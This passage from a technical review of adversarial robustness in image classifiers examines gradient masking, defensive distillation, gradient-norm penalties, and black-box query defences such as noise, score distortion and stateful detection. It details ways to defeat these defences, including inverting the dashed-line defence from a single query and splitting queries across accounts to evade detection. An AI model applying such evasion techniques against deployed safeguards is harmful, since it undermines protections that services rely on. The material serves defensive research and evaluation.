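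Neither kind of rescaling has to slow an attack. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry for ℓ∞ attacks and divides the gradient by its length for ℓ2 attacks, so its steps are equally long whether the gradient's norm is 3.8 or 0.67. Normalising does not help if the gradient has rounded to zero, but the attacker can instead use a margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. This loss contains no probabilities, so it cannot saturate. In the example, its gradient has a length of 10, 100 or 1,000 but always points the same way, so an attack with normalised steps takes the same path against all three models.

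Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD on the cross-entropy hardly worked, because almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack effective. They also compared the margin loss with their DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. The margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse on some models and at most 5 points better on others.

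### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to fail this way is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It relies on a temperature T, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

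1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the high temperature to make the network less sensitive to its input, and expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. They had rejected double backpropagation because it reduces sensitivity only to infinitesimal changes to the training images.

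The original experiments tested defensive distillation against JSMA, which could change at most 112 input values per image. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy. It made some gradients as much as 10³⁰ times smaller. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also withstood FGSM.

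In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained where the small gradients came from. A network trained to give confident answers at a temperature of 100 learns logits about 100 times larger. The average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100, so it saturates and most gradients round to zero. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes to the attack. The distilled network then gave the attacker's chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, with about 36 pixels changed on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded for 86% of images and needed 45 pixels.

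Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attacks later succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried, in all three norms. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, the mean ℓ2 perturbation rose with distillation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, so there may have been some benefit, but far less than an attack success rate of 5% had suggested. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the distance to the adversarial examples that their own attack found was unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05. Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM work again, and this remained unexplained.

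An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needs only the predicted label and broke distilled networks too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term gradient masking, showed that adversarial examples built on a substitute model also transfer to distilled networks. The same paper tested networks trained to resist perturbations of a given size. When that size was 0.15, transferred examples fooled the network at rates of up to 71.25%, but when it was 0.3, the attack stopped working. The paper concludes that making a model robust only to infinitesimal changes is a form of gradient masking. This conclusion directly challenges gradient-norm penalties, which act on infinitesimal changes. The inventors of defensive distillation conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation*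 (2017) that attacks could evade their method, and proposed a variant.

### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation turned out to be one case of many. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed or argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the authors' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three types and an attack on each:

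- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the defence as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices for each input. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs its own optimisation loop on each image. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

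These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely. The seventh, which projects each image onto the outputs of an image generator, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

The thermometer encoding paper's own results show signs of this problem. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so the input changes in jumps. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Examples transferred from another network lowered this to 67%, although an attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who can't. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the encoding lowered accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial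 training achieves without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues also reject computing time as a measure of robustness. In their view, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness.

A gradient-norm penalty adds no jumps, randomness or loops that would obfuscate the network's gradients. But training can mask gradients even in an ordinary differentiable network, as it did with distillation. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* gives an example closer to a norm penalty, in which a regularisation term pushes a network's sigmoid units into the flat parts of their curves, where gradients vanish.

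### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Masking still appears in current work. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half the time, the training procedure replaces the guess with a random label. This training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, it took about 300 minutes instead of 20.

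The clean accuracy of that network was 88.50%, compared with 90.74% after ordinary training. Under 250 steps of ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 7, the reinforcement-learning network kept 55.77% and the ordinary one 5.00%. Other attacks removed almost the whole advantage:

| Attack on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
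| ℓ∞ PGD, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| ℓ2 PGD examples built on an ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The difference under ℓ∞ PGD did not exceed four points at any budget. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial examples still exist and that their method only makes them harder to find with gradients.

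The paper's figures also prove that its ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples, though the paper does not make the comparison that shows this. Any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so it also fits within an ℓ2 budget of 2. ℓ2 PGD with that budget left the network with 69.05% accuracy, but ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 left it with 15.76%, so the true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2 is at most 15.76%. At 16/255, the ℓ2 length is at most 3.48, so the true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, compared with the 65.52% measured using ℓ2 PGD.

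Zou and colleagues attribute the failure of ℓ2 PGD to small and unstable gradients. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, and the cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2, compared with 0.8. The small length is a doubtful explanation, because their ℓ2 attack normalises each step. The changing direction is more plausible, since steps in opposing directions cancel out. Numerical rounding may also contribute. Computing the ℓ2 length requires squaring each gradient entry, and the square of a tiny entry can round to zero even though the entry itself keeps its sign. An ℓ2 attack with a margin loss would help tell these causes apart.

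They also trained a network with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It kept 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training. Square Attack uses no gradients, so part of this gain is probably real. The gain may come from longer training, though, because the combined method used adversarial examples for 20 times as many passes. Gradient masking also remained. The network kept 46.91% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD examples generated on itself, but only 22.56% under examples generated on an adversarially trained network.

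### Aligning gradients with features

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) changes the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It penalises 1 minus the cosine between a layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features, in the first three layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. At the input, for example, if the gradient points along the image itself, a small perturbation at right angles to the image leaves the loss unchanged to first order. A perturbation along the image only makes it brighter or darker, which most networks tolerate.

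The alignment was much weaker on test images than on training images, with a cosine of only 0.52 to 0.54 compared with about 0.94. At a cosine of 0.54, the part of the gradient at right angles to the features has 84% of the gradient's length, so the first-order argument implies little protection on test images.

Lin and colleagues attacked only images that all their models classified correctly, and averaged the results over five training runs:

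| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

DeepDefense leads adversarial training by 50 points under PGD but trails it by almost nine under targeted APGD. Switching from APGD to its targeted version lowers the DeepDefense network's accuracy by 38 points and the adversarially trained network's by 14. A large drop from a change of attack loss is typical of masking, and this one resembles the drop in Pang and colleagues' model under the DLR loss. Square Attack, which ignores gradients, leaves the DeepDefense network with 57.25% accuracy. If it had the same perturbation budget as targeted APGD, that figure overstates the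 network's robustness, because many of the images it failed on do have adversarial examples that its random search missed with a limited number of queries.

The AutoAttack results cannot be right at that budget. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, which fooled the ordinary network on every image, so the network's accuracy under AutoAttack should also be 0%, not 86.34%. The attack probably ran with a much smaller budget or a faulty setting. The paper omits the attack settings, so readers cannot check this, and the figures are not evidence for or against any of the models.

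The claim that attacks need 20 to 30 times larger perturbations rests on DeepFool and EADEN, an attack that minimises a mix of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. The evidence shown is one example image per attack, with the perturbation measured as mean squared error. If the factor refers to that measure, the perturbations are only about 4.5 to 5.5 times longer, because the error grows with the square of the length. More importantly, both attacks follow gradients. Lin and colleagues explain that the alignment steers DeepFool along the image, the direction in which most networks are naturally most robust. DeepFool then returns a large perturbation because it searched in a poor direction, and there may be a much closer adversarial example in another direction.

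The one-pixel attack changes one pixel by a large amount without using gradients, and in the example given, DeepDefense was as vulnerable to it as the other models. Lin and colleagues take this as a likely limit of gradient-based penalties in general. The inference is weak, because a model can resist small changes across the whole image without resisting one large change. The targeted APGD results are better evidence against DeepDefense. Showing that the method is robust would require a stated budget, a working AutoAttack run and tests on examples transferred from other networks.

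### Tests for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, which correspond to the first five tests below. The last two tests come from the failures of distillation and of badly tuned attacks.

| Test | Sign of masking | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare one step with many | One step succeeds more often | FGSM beats PGD |
| Try transferred or gradient-free attacks | They beat the white-box attack | Zou and colleagues: 8.29% accuracy under transfer, 48.84% under direct attack |
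| Remove the budget | Accuracy stays above 0% | An attacker who may replace the whole image still fails |
| Sample 100,000 or more random points within the budget | Sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | Random noise beats PGD |
| Increase the budget | Accuracy barely falls | Zou and colleagues: 71.17% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 69.05% at 2 |
| Change the loss or rescale the logits | Accuracy collapses | Defensive distillation |
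| Add steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | The original attack stopped too early |

A defence can also combine masking with real robustness. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, suggest that high accuracy under white-box attack but moderate accuracy under black-box attack indicates both. The black-box accuracy is then the better estimate of robustness, although it too is only an upper bound.

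Passing these tests is weak evidence that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated a clean result as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and had passed all five tests. The paper tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 on 100 ImageNet classes. Under ten steps of PGD, the network kept 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with noise in the weights. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network kept only 44.50%. The noise had made the network less robust, although it had appeared to improve accuracy under attack by almost ten points. Popovic and colleagues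 recommend adding averaged gradients to the tests, but expect that even this will miss some cases.

Certified bounds avoid the problem because a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. Rescaling cannot make a model falsely appear robust under a Lipschitz bound, because the factor cancels out. Neither can saturation, if the bound uses logits instead of probabilities.

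The distances within which a model can be proved robust are usually short. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. A low certified figure doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak, because the proof method may underestimate its robustness. Proofs and attacks are most informative together, since true robust accuracy lies between the share of images proved robust and the share that survives every attack tried.

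### Gradient-norm penalties under these tests

The best-tested penalised networks pass these checks. Saturation cannot explain the Swin transformer's 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Transferred examples did less damage than direct attacks, and accuracy fell steadily to zero as the budget grew. Finlay and Oberman's results include a decision-based attack, which a flat loss does not affect. Randomised smoothing, which does not rely on attacks, certified the correct label at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for 37% of images with their strongly penalised network and 8% with the undefended one.

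Ross and Doshi-Velez's early networks resisted transferred examples but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which is the reverse of the pattern that gradient masking produces.

Jakubovitz and Giryes's Jacobian penalty has much weaker support. They tested it with three attacks that all follow gradients and all failed against distilled networks, so their results cannot rule out gradient masking.

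Gradient-norm penalties can therefore produce real robustness, and masking is not the main reason for the best results. The concern about infinitesimal changes is partly justified, since the protection weakens faster than that of adversarial training as the budget grows. But none of these studies used an attack designed against the penalty, so the true figures may be somewhat lower. The conclusion also may not hold for a new network, because saturation lowers the penalty too. A developer who sees the gradient norm fall during training cannot tell from that alone whether the adversarial examples have moved.

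### Gradient-norm penalties as an attack tool

Attackers can use the same penalty. An adversarial example built on one network often fails on another because it sits on a narrow peak of the loss, and the other network's peak is in a slightly different place. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, therefore search for adversarial examples where the loss is both high and flat. They maximise

L(x) − λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂

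over the perturbed image x, while the network's weights stay fixed. The exact gradient of the penalty needs second derivatives, which they avoid with the same kind of finite difference that Finlay and Oberman used for training. Each step computes the ordinary gradient g₁ at the current image and another gradient, g₂, a distance of 0.01 farther along g₁. The attack then moves along the sign of

(1 + β)g₁ − βg₂, with β = 0.8

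If the gradient is the same at both points, this reduces to g₁, giving an ordinary step. If the loss gets steeper along g₁, subtracting g₂ turns the search away from directions in which the slope is growing. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation per step.

Wu and colleagues built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 5,000 ImageNet images and tested them on ten other networks. The penalty raised the average success rate of an iterative FGSM attack from 27.46% to 53.97% with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and from 11.70% to 22.38% with a limit of 4/255. It also helped the attacker against six defences, including three networks trained on adversarial examples from several other models. At a limit of 16/255, it added 11 to 15 percentage points to the success rate of a stronger transfer attack.

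## Defences that lengthen the attacker's search

An attacker who sees only a model's scores has to estimate the input gradient from queries, often hundreds for one adversarial example. A company that runs its model as an online service can make this harder by returning less information with each answer, or it can look for the many near-identical queries that an attack produces. Neither approach removes the adversarial examples, so both help only to the extent that they make the attacker search longer.

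### Gradients from score differences

Score-based attacks usually try to lower the margin f(x), which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. To estimate the gradient of the margin, the attacker computes

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ uᵢ · (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ

The m vectors uᵢ are random directions with independent Gaussian entries, and μ is a small step size. The fraction is roughly the slope of the margin along uᵢ. Multiplying it by uᵢ gives a vector that points along uᵢ if the margin rises that way and against uᵢ if it falls. Over many directions, the parts at right angles to the true gradient cancel out and the gradient remains. The attacker then takes a step against ĝ, as in PGD.

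The cancellation is slow for images. On a CIFAR-10 image, an estimate from 50 directions has a cosine of only about 0.13 with the true gradient. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.018, though, so even this poor estimate helps over many steps.

Random search does without a gradient. For each trial change μu, the attacker needs only the sign of

h = f(x + μu) − f(x)

and keeps the change if h is negative. Square Attack works this way, with square patches of colour as the trial changes. In tests by Javeri and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.38% of images and needed 112 queries on average.

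### The arithmetic of noise

Suppose a service adds noise to its scores, so that a score difference has a random error with standard deviation 0.01. If a trial step changes the true margin by 0.001, one comparison gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging n repeats divides the standard deviation by √n, so after 100 repeats it is also 0.001, and the sign is wrong only 16% of the time. If the step changes the margin by 0.0005, the attacker needs 400 repeats to reach the same error rate.

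The number of repeats therefore grows with the inverse square of the slope. A gradient-norm penalty that makes the slope ten times smaller multiplies the repeats by 100 if the noise stays the same.

An attacker can reduce the number of repeated queries in two ways. One is to increase μ. Where the margin is close to linear, doubling μ doubles the signal, which cuts the repeats to a quarter. The other is available to an attacker who estimates gradients. Averaging eventually overcomes the noise if the errors are independent, and this attacker can average over fresh directions instead of repeating queries.

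The benefit of a small gradient also depends on where the noise enters. If the defender adds noise of size ν to the image instead of the scores, the returned difference is, to first order,

g · (μu + ν(v₁ − v₂))

where g is the gradient of the margin and v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random vectors for the two queries. A smaller g shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. The ratio of noise to signal is about √2 · ν/μ whatever the size of the gradient, so a gradient-norm penalty adds nothing here directly.

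### Random noise on inputs and outputs

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies a service that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each query image, runs the classifier once, and returns the scores. Its analysis also focuses on the ratio ν/μ. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, by the formula above, an attacker needs about 800 repeats to bring the noise down to the level of the signal. With both at 0.01, the attacker needs only two. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, a gradient-estimation attack called NES almost never failed at that second setting.

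Attackers cannot raise the step size μ indefinitely, because the gradient estimate gets worse as the margin stops being linear. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of the NES attack from 5.1% to 22.8%. Defenders are also limited in how much noise they can add, because it reduces clean accuracy. Noise of scale ν = 0.02 lowered the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 96.60% to 93.60%.

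Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, averaging ten repeats raised the success rate of NES on CIFAR-10 from 51.6% to 65.8%, while the queries per success rose from 1,448 to 5,763. But ten repeats are far too few for that ratio of ν to μ. When they tuned μ and the number of repeats for each attack, NES succeeded on 95% of images with 843 queries on average, compared with 99% and 466 queries on the undefended network. Square Attack still succeeded on 88.4%, with 762 queries instead of 137. Against an attacker who adjusts these settings, the noise mostly increased the number of queries needed, by a factor of two to six.

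Adding noise helped more when the network was adversarially trained. Square Attack succeeded on 50.1% of images against such a network without noise and on 27.0% when the service added noise. Adversarially trained networks tolerate larger noise, so Qin and colleagues could set the noise level ν to 0.05 and lose only about two points of clean accuracy.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a random number, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not fall. They compared this with four settings of older noise defences on a CIFAR-10 network, using a Square Attack that averaged one, five or ten answers at each of up to 1,000 search steps. Success rates are followed by the average number of queries per success:

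| Defence | One answer | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.76% (48) | 77.36% (683) | 82.70% (1,829) |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.01% (59) | 67.19% (815) | 74.17% (2,458) |
| Noise on the logits | 56.51% (56) | 66.41% (662) | 69.91% (2,380) |
| Noise on internal features | 58.90% (49) | 66.81% (864) | 71.59% (3,539) |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% (47) | 50.50% (1,287) | 55.48% (5,164) |
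| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% (10) | 41.22% (101) | 42.53% (362) |

Averaging raised the success rate against every defence but required many more queries. Random scaling held up best, but a better attack on it than averaging is to minimise a ratio of gaps between logits, like the DLR loss in AutoAttack, because scaling doesn't change the ratio. If the top class leads the second by 3 and the third by 6, doubling the logits makes the gaps 6 and 12, and the ratio is still 0.5. The service in this threat model returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can compute the ratio without any noise. If it returned only probabilities, their logarithms would give the same ratio, except where rounding had turned small probabilities into zero.

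Randomness can even help the attacker when it affects the predicted label. If noise makes a classifier err on a particular image 5% of the time, an attacker who can submit that image 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one error. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues advise designers of white-box defences to avoid randomness where they can, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

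### Scores altered to mislead the search

Attackers cannot average away a deterministic defence by repeating queries, because it adds no random noise. In 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) introduced a deterministic defence that keeps the top label but changes the margin the attacker sees. Its linear form reverses the slope within short intervals, so a step that lowers the true margin appears to raise it. An attacker who knows this can maximise the reported margin instead of minimising it. A second form uses a sine-like curve, so the reported margin rises with the true margin in some places and falls in others.

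Dashtbani and colleagues beat the sine-like form with an attack that reverses direction whenever it goes ten steps without progress. It succeeded 81.42% of the time, compared with 45.80% for ordinary Square Attack, but the queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes much the same attack. On an ImageNet network with a limit of 2,500 queries, their version lowered accuracy under attack from 52.4% to 36.8% for the sine-like form and from 73.4% to 22.2% for the linear one.

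Fu and colleagues' own defence divides the margin into intervals of length τ = 6. Within each interval, narrow bands of true margins alternate between an upper and a lower branch. As the true margin falls, the returned margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower one. For a true margin of 8, the defence returns 9.2 on the upper branch or 7.2 on the lower one. They argue that the attacker cannot tell the branches apart and so cannot know which direction to search. In their tests, the network kept 60.9% accuracy against the most effective of four search strategies, compared with 1.6% without a defence.

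The formulas do not support that argument, however. Values from the lower branch always fall in the first 30% of an interval, which here means between 6 and 7.8, and values from the upper branch always fall above that. An attacker who knows the two settings can therefore identify the branch and undo the change:

- 7.2 is on the lower branch, so the true margin is 6 + (1.8 − 1.2)/0.3 = 8
- 9.2 is on the upper branch, so the true margin is 6 + (3.2 − 1.8)/0.7 = 8

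One query is enough. The defence works only against attackers who do not know the settings or do not think to use them.

### Gradient Confusion

The defence that Javeri and colleagues propose, Gradient Confusion, is harder to undo because the change depends on the model's own derivatives at each image. For every query, the service does the following:

1. It computes the true probabilities and the Jacobian of the logits.
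2. From these it works out what gradient the returned margin should have in order to point as far as possible from the true one.
3. It searches for a probability vector close to the true one whose margin comes nearest to having that gradient.
4. It rescales the result to add up to 1 and, if the top class has changed, swaps two scores to restore it.

This adds about 15% to the time per query. The search in step 3 limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5, out of a possible 2. But on 1,000 ImageNet images, the average change was 0.58 and the largest was 1.25, probably because the rescaling and the swap come after the search. The other defences in the comparison changed the scores by 0.11 to 0.33 on average, so this one is worse for users who rely on the confidence scores.

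With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, Gradient Confusion reduced the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% under the ℓ∞ budget, and from 87.76% to 4.15% under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it reduced the ℓ∞ success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%, but the sine-like AAA lowered it further, to 26.74%.

In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test, the defence reduced the average number of queries per successful attack from 112 to 11, because the attack now succeeds only on images that take very few queries. Including failed attempts, the attacker uses about 2,270 queries for each adversarial example, compared with 119 on the undefended network. This nineteenfold increase assumes that the attacker never gives up on an image before the query limit. Since successes take 11 queries on average, at least 78% of them must take fewer than 50, so an attacker who gives up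 at 50 and moves on to another image needs at most about 210 queries per adversarial example. The defence is therefore much more useful for protecting one particular image than for stopping an attacker who would accept any image.

Javeri and colleagues support the design with a theorem about gradient-estimation attacks. During such an attack, the average squared gradient of the true margin approaches zero as the search settles, and the theorem gives an upper bound on this average. Misleading scores raise the bound, and Javeri and colleagues infer that the attacker needs more queries. This does not follow, because a higher upper bound allows slower progress but does not guarantee it. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to Qin and colleagues' analysis, which needed lower bounds but proved only upper ones.

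Another problem is their reason for recommending p = 0, where p is the probability that the service answers a query with the true scores. They recommend it because the bound then grows without limit, but the rearrangement divides by p, so this can happen even when the "misleading" scores are identical to the true ones.

Their other theorem gives a lower bound on how often random search keeps a bad step or rejects a good one. For small steps, this error rate is at least the angle between the true and returned gradients divided by 180°, minus a correction that grows with the step size and the number of pixels. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean angle was 25° to 28°. Ignoring the correction, 28° means about 16% wrong decisions, mostly on steps nearly at right angles to the true gradient, which barely change the true margin. Following a gradient that is 28° off still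 lowers the true margin at 88% of the best rate. The argument from the first theorem needs angles above 90°. The measured angles therefore seem too small to explain the fall in success from 99% to 31%. Sudden jumps in the returned scores between neighbouring images might be part of the cause, and neither theorem covers them because both assume that the scores change continuously.

The tests against adaptive attacks are also weak. On the vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded 24.04% of the time when it averaged ten answers and 30.12% when it reversed direction after ten failures. Ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83% of images under the ℓ∞ budget, so if the budgets match, both adaptations made the attack less effective. Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so averaging ten answers reveals no more than a single answer would, and the reversing attack was designed for AAA. An attack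 designed for Gradient Confusion could do better than any of these.

Random scaling, AAA, the dashed-line method and Gradient Confusion all return the true top label, so they do not affect attacks that read only labels. Altering the scores therefore cannot force an attacker to make more queries than a label-only attack needs, though that number can be large. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), the label-only Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries per CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but it had to reach a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

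### Detecting similar queries

Chen and colleagues try to recognise the search itself. Both NES and the Boundary Attack submit long runs of images that differ only slightly, which ordinary users rarely do. Their system, called a stateful defence because it remembers earlier queries, works as follows:

1. A separate neural network turns each incoming image into 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers.
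2. The system measures the average distance from the new image to the 50 most similar ones in that account's history.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them in random order.
4. The service closes the account and clears its history, so the attacker has to open another account to continue.

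The Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections per adversarial example, and a label-only version of NES triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible when the system compares each query with 50 others.

An attacker who knows about the system can disguise the queries. Chen and colleagues tried changing the brightness, rotating the image and similar edits. The most effective disguise was a neural network trained to produce versions of an image that are far apart but keep the same label. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time, and each success took 13,400 queries and triggered 97 detections. An attack that trained a local copy of the model on scattered queries triggered 82 detections but worked on 14% of images.

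The dollar estimate assumes an attacker who wants to use a single account without ever triggering a detection, and who knows when the next query would raise a flag. The service keeps the last 10,000 queries, so before each flag the attacker submits 10,000 unrelated images to push the attack queries out of the history. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price of Google's image-recognition service at the time, they cost $1,455, or about $1,500. Without the defence, the attacker would pay only for the attack's own 13,400 queries, about $20. Storing the history costs the service less than a tenth of a cent per user per month. If the service instead keeps every query for 100 hours and the attacker waits for the history to expire each time, one adversarial example takes 404 days.

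The figure of $1,500 depends heavily on these assumptions:

- It is proportional to the length of the history. Keeping 1,000 queries would give about $150, and keeping 100,000 would give about $15,000.
- Each flush of the history costs $15, so an attacker who can open a new account for less than that would do so instead. At $1 per account, the attack costs about $117.
- An account with 50 queries or fewer can never trigger a detection. Splitting the 13,400 queries among 268 accounts would avoid the system altogether.
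- The service returns only labels. Square Attack needs about 112 queries when it can see scores and any error will do, which is enough for two detections, or about $30.

The defence therefore depends on linking queries to one attacker. Comparing each query with those of all users, not just one account, would make it less useful to split an attack across accounts, but it would also make an innocent image more likely to resemble a stored query. The later systems Blacklight and PIHA use compact fingerprints of the images to look for similar queries, and Blacklight rejects suspicious ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, measured both systems and found that catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones. Spacing the attack queries farther apart made this trade-off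 worse for the defender, but it also makes the attacker's gradient estimates cruder, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments with a large μ. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Transfer attacks can do the whole search on another model, which leaves no series of similar queries for the defence to detect.

### A step limit in a white-box test

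Some papers on white-box defences also report the length of the attacker's search as a measure of strength. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., 2025) defends ImageBind, which places images, text and other kinds of data in a shared embedding space. The attacker alters an image slightly so that its embedding matches that of a chosen text, such as "a man in a prison cell". The defence first passes the image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and rebuilds it. This tends to remove small perturbations.

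In the test of attack cost, the attacker could run PGD through the VAE and the encoder together for up to 3,000 steps. An attack succeeded if the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the target text reached 0.8. Without the VAE, attacks generally succeeded in fewer than 1,000 steps. With it, every attack failed, and most ended with a similarity below 0.19.

The similarity threshold of 0.8 is strict. On the undefended system, the downstream classifier first gave the attacker's label at an average similarity of 0.52, so some attacks that miss 0.8 could still do harm. This matters little for the attacks that ended below 0.19, because they barely raised the similarity above the 0.09 or so that unaltered images have to the target text.

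Reaching a step limit without success shows only that one attack, with its particular settings, needs more than that many steps. Here the increase over the undefended system is at least threefold, but 3,000 steps is not many, since Carlini and Wagner's attack used up to 200,000 for one image and target. If the similarity was still rising at step 3,000, that would suggest a longer run could succeed. Levelling off near the starting point suggests instead that the gradient gave the attack no useful direction, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. Akbarian and colleagues themselves say that the VAE disrupts the flow of gradients. In that case, more steps of the same attack would not settle whether the system can be attacked.

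Athalye and colleagues' attacks on obfuscated gradients are a better test. They suit this defence because a VAE returns roughly the image it receives, so the attacker can leave the VAE out when computing the gradient. If these attacks succeeded in a few hundred steps, the 3,000 failed steps would not show how much computation it takes to defeat the defence.

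## The compute cost of attacking language models

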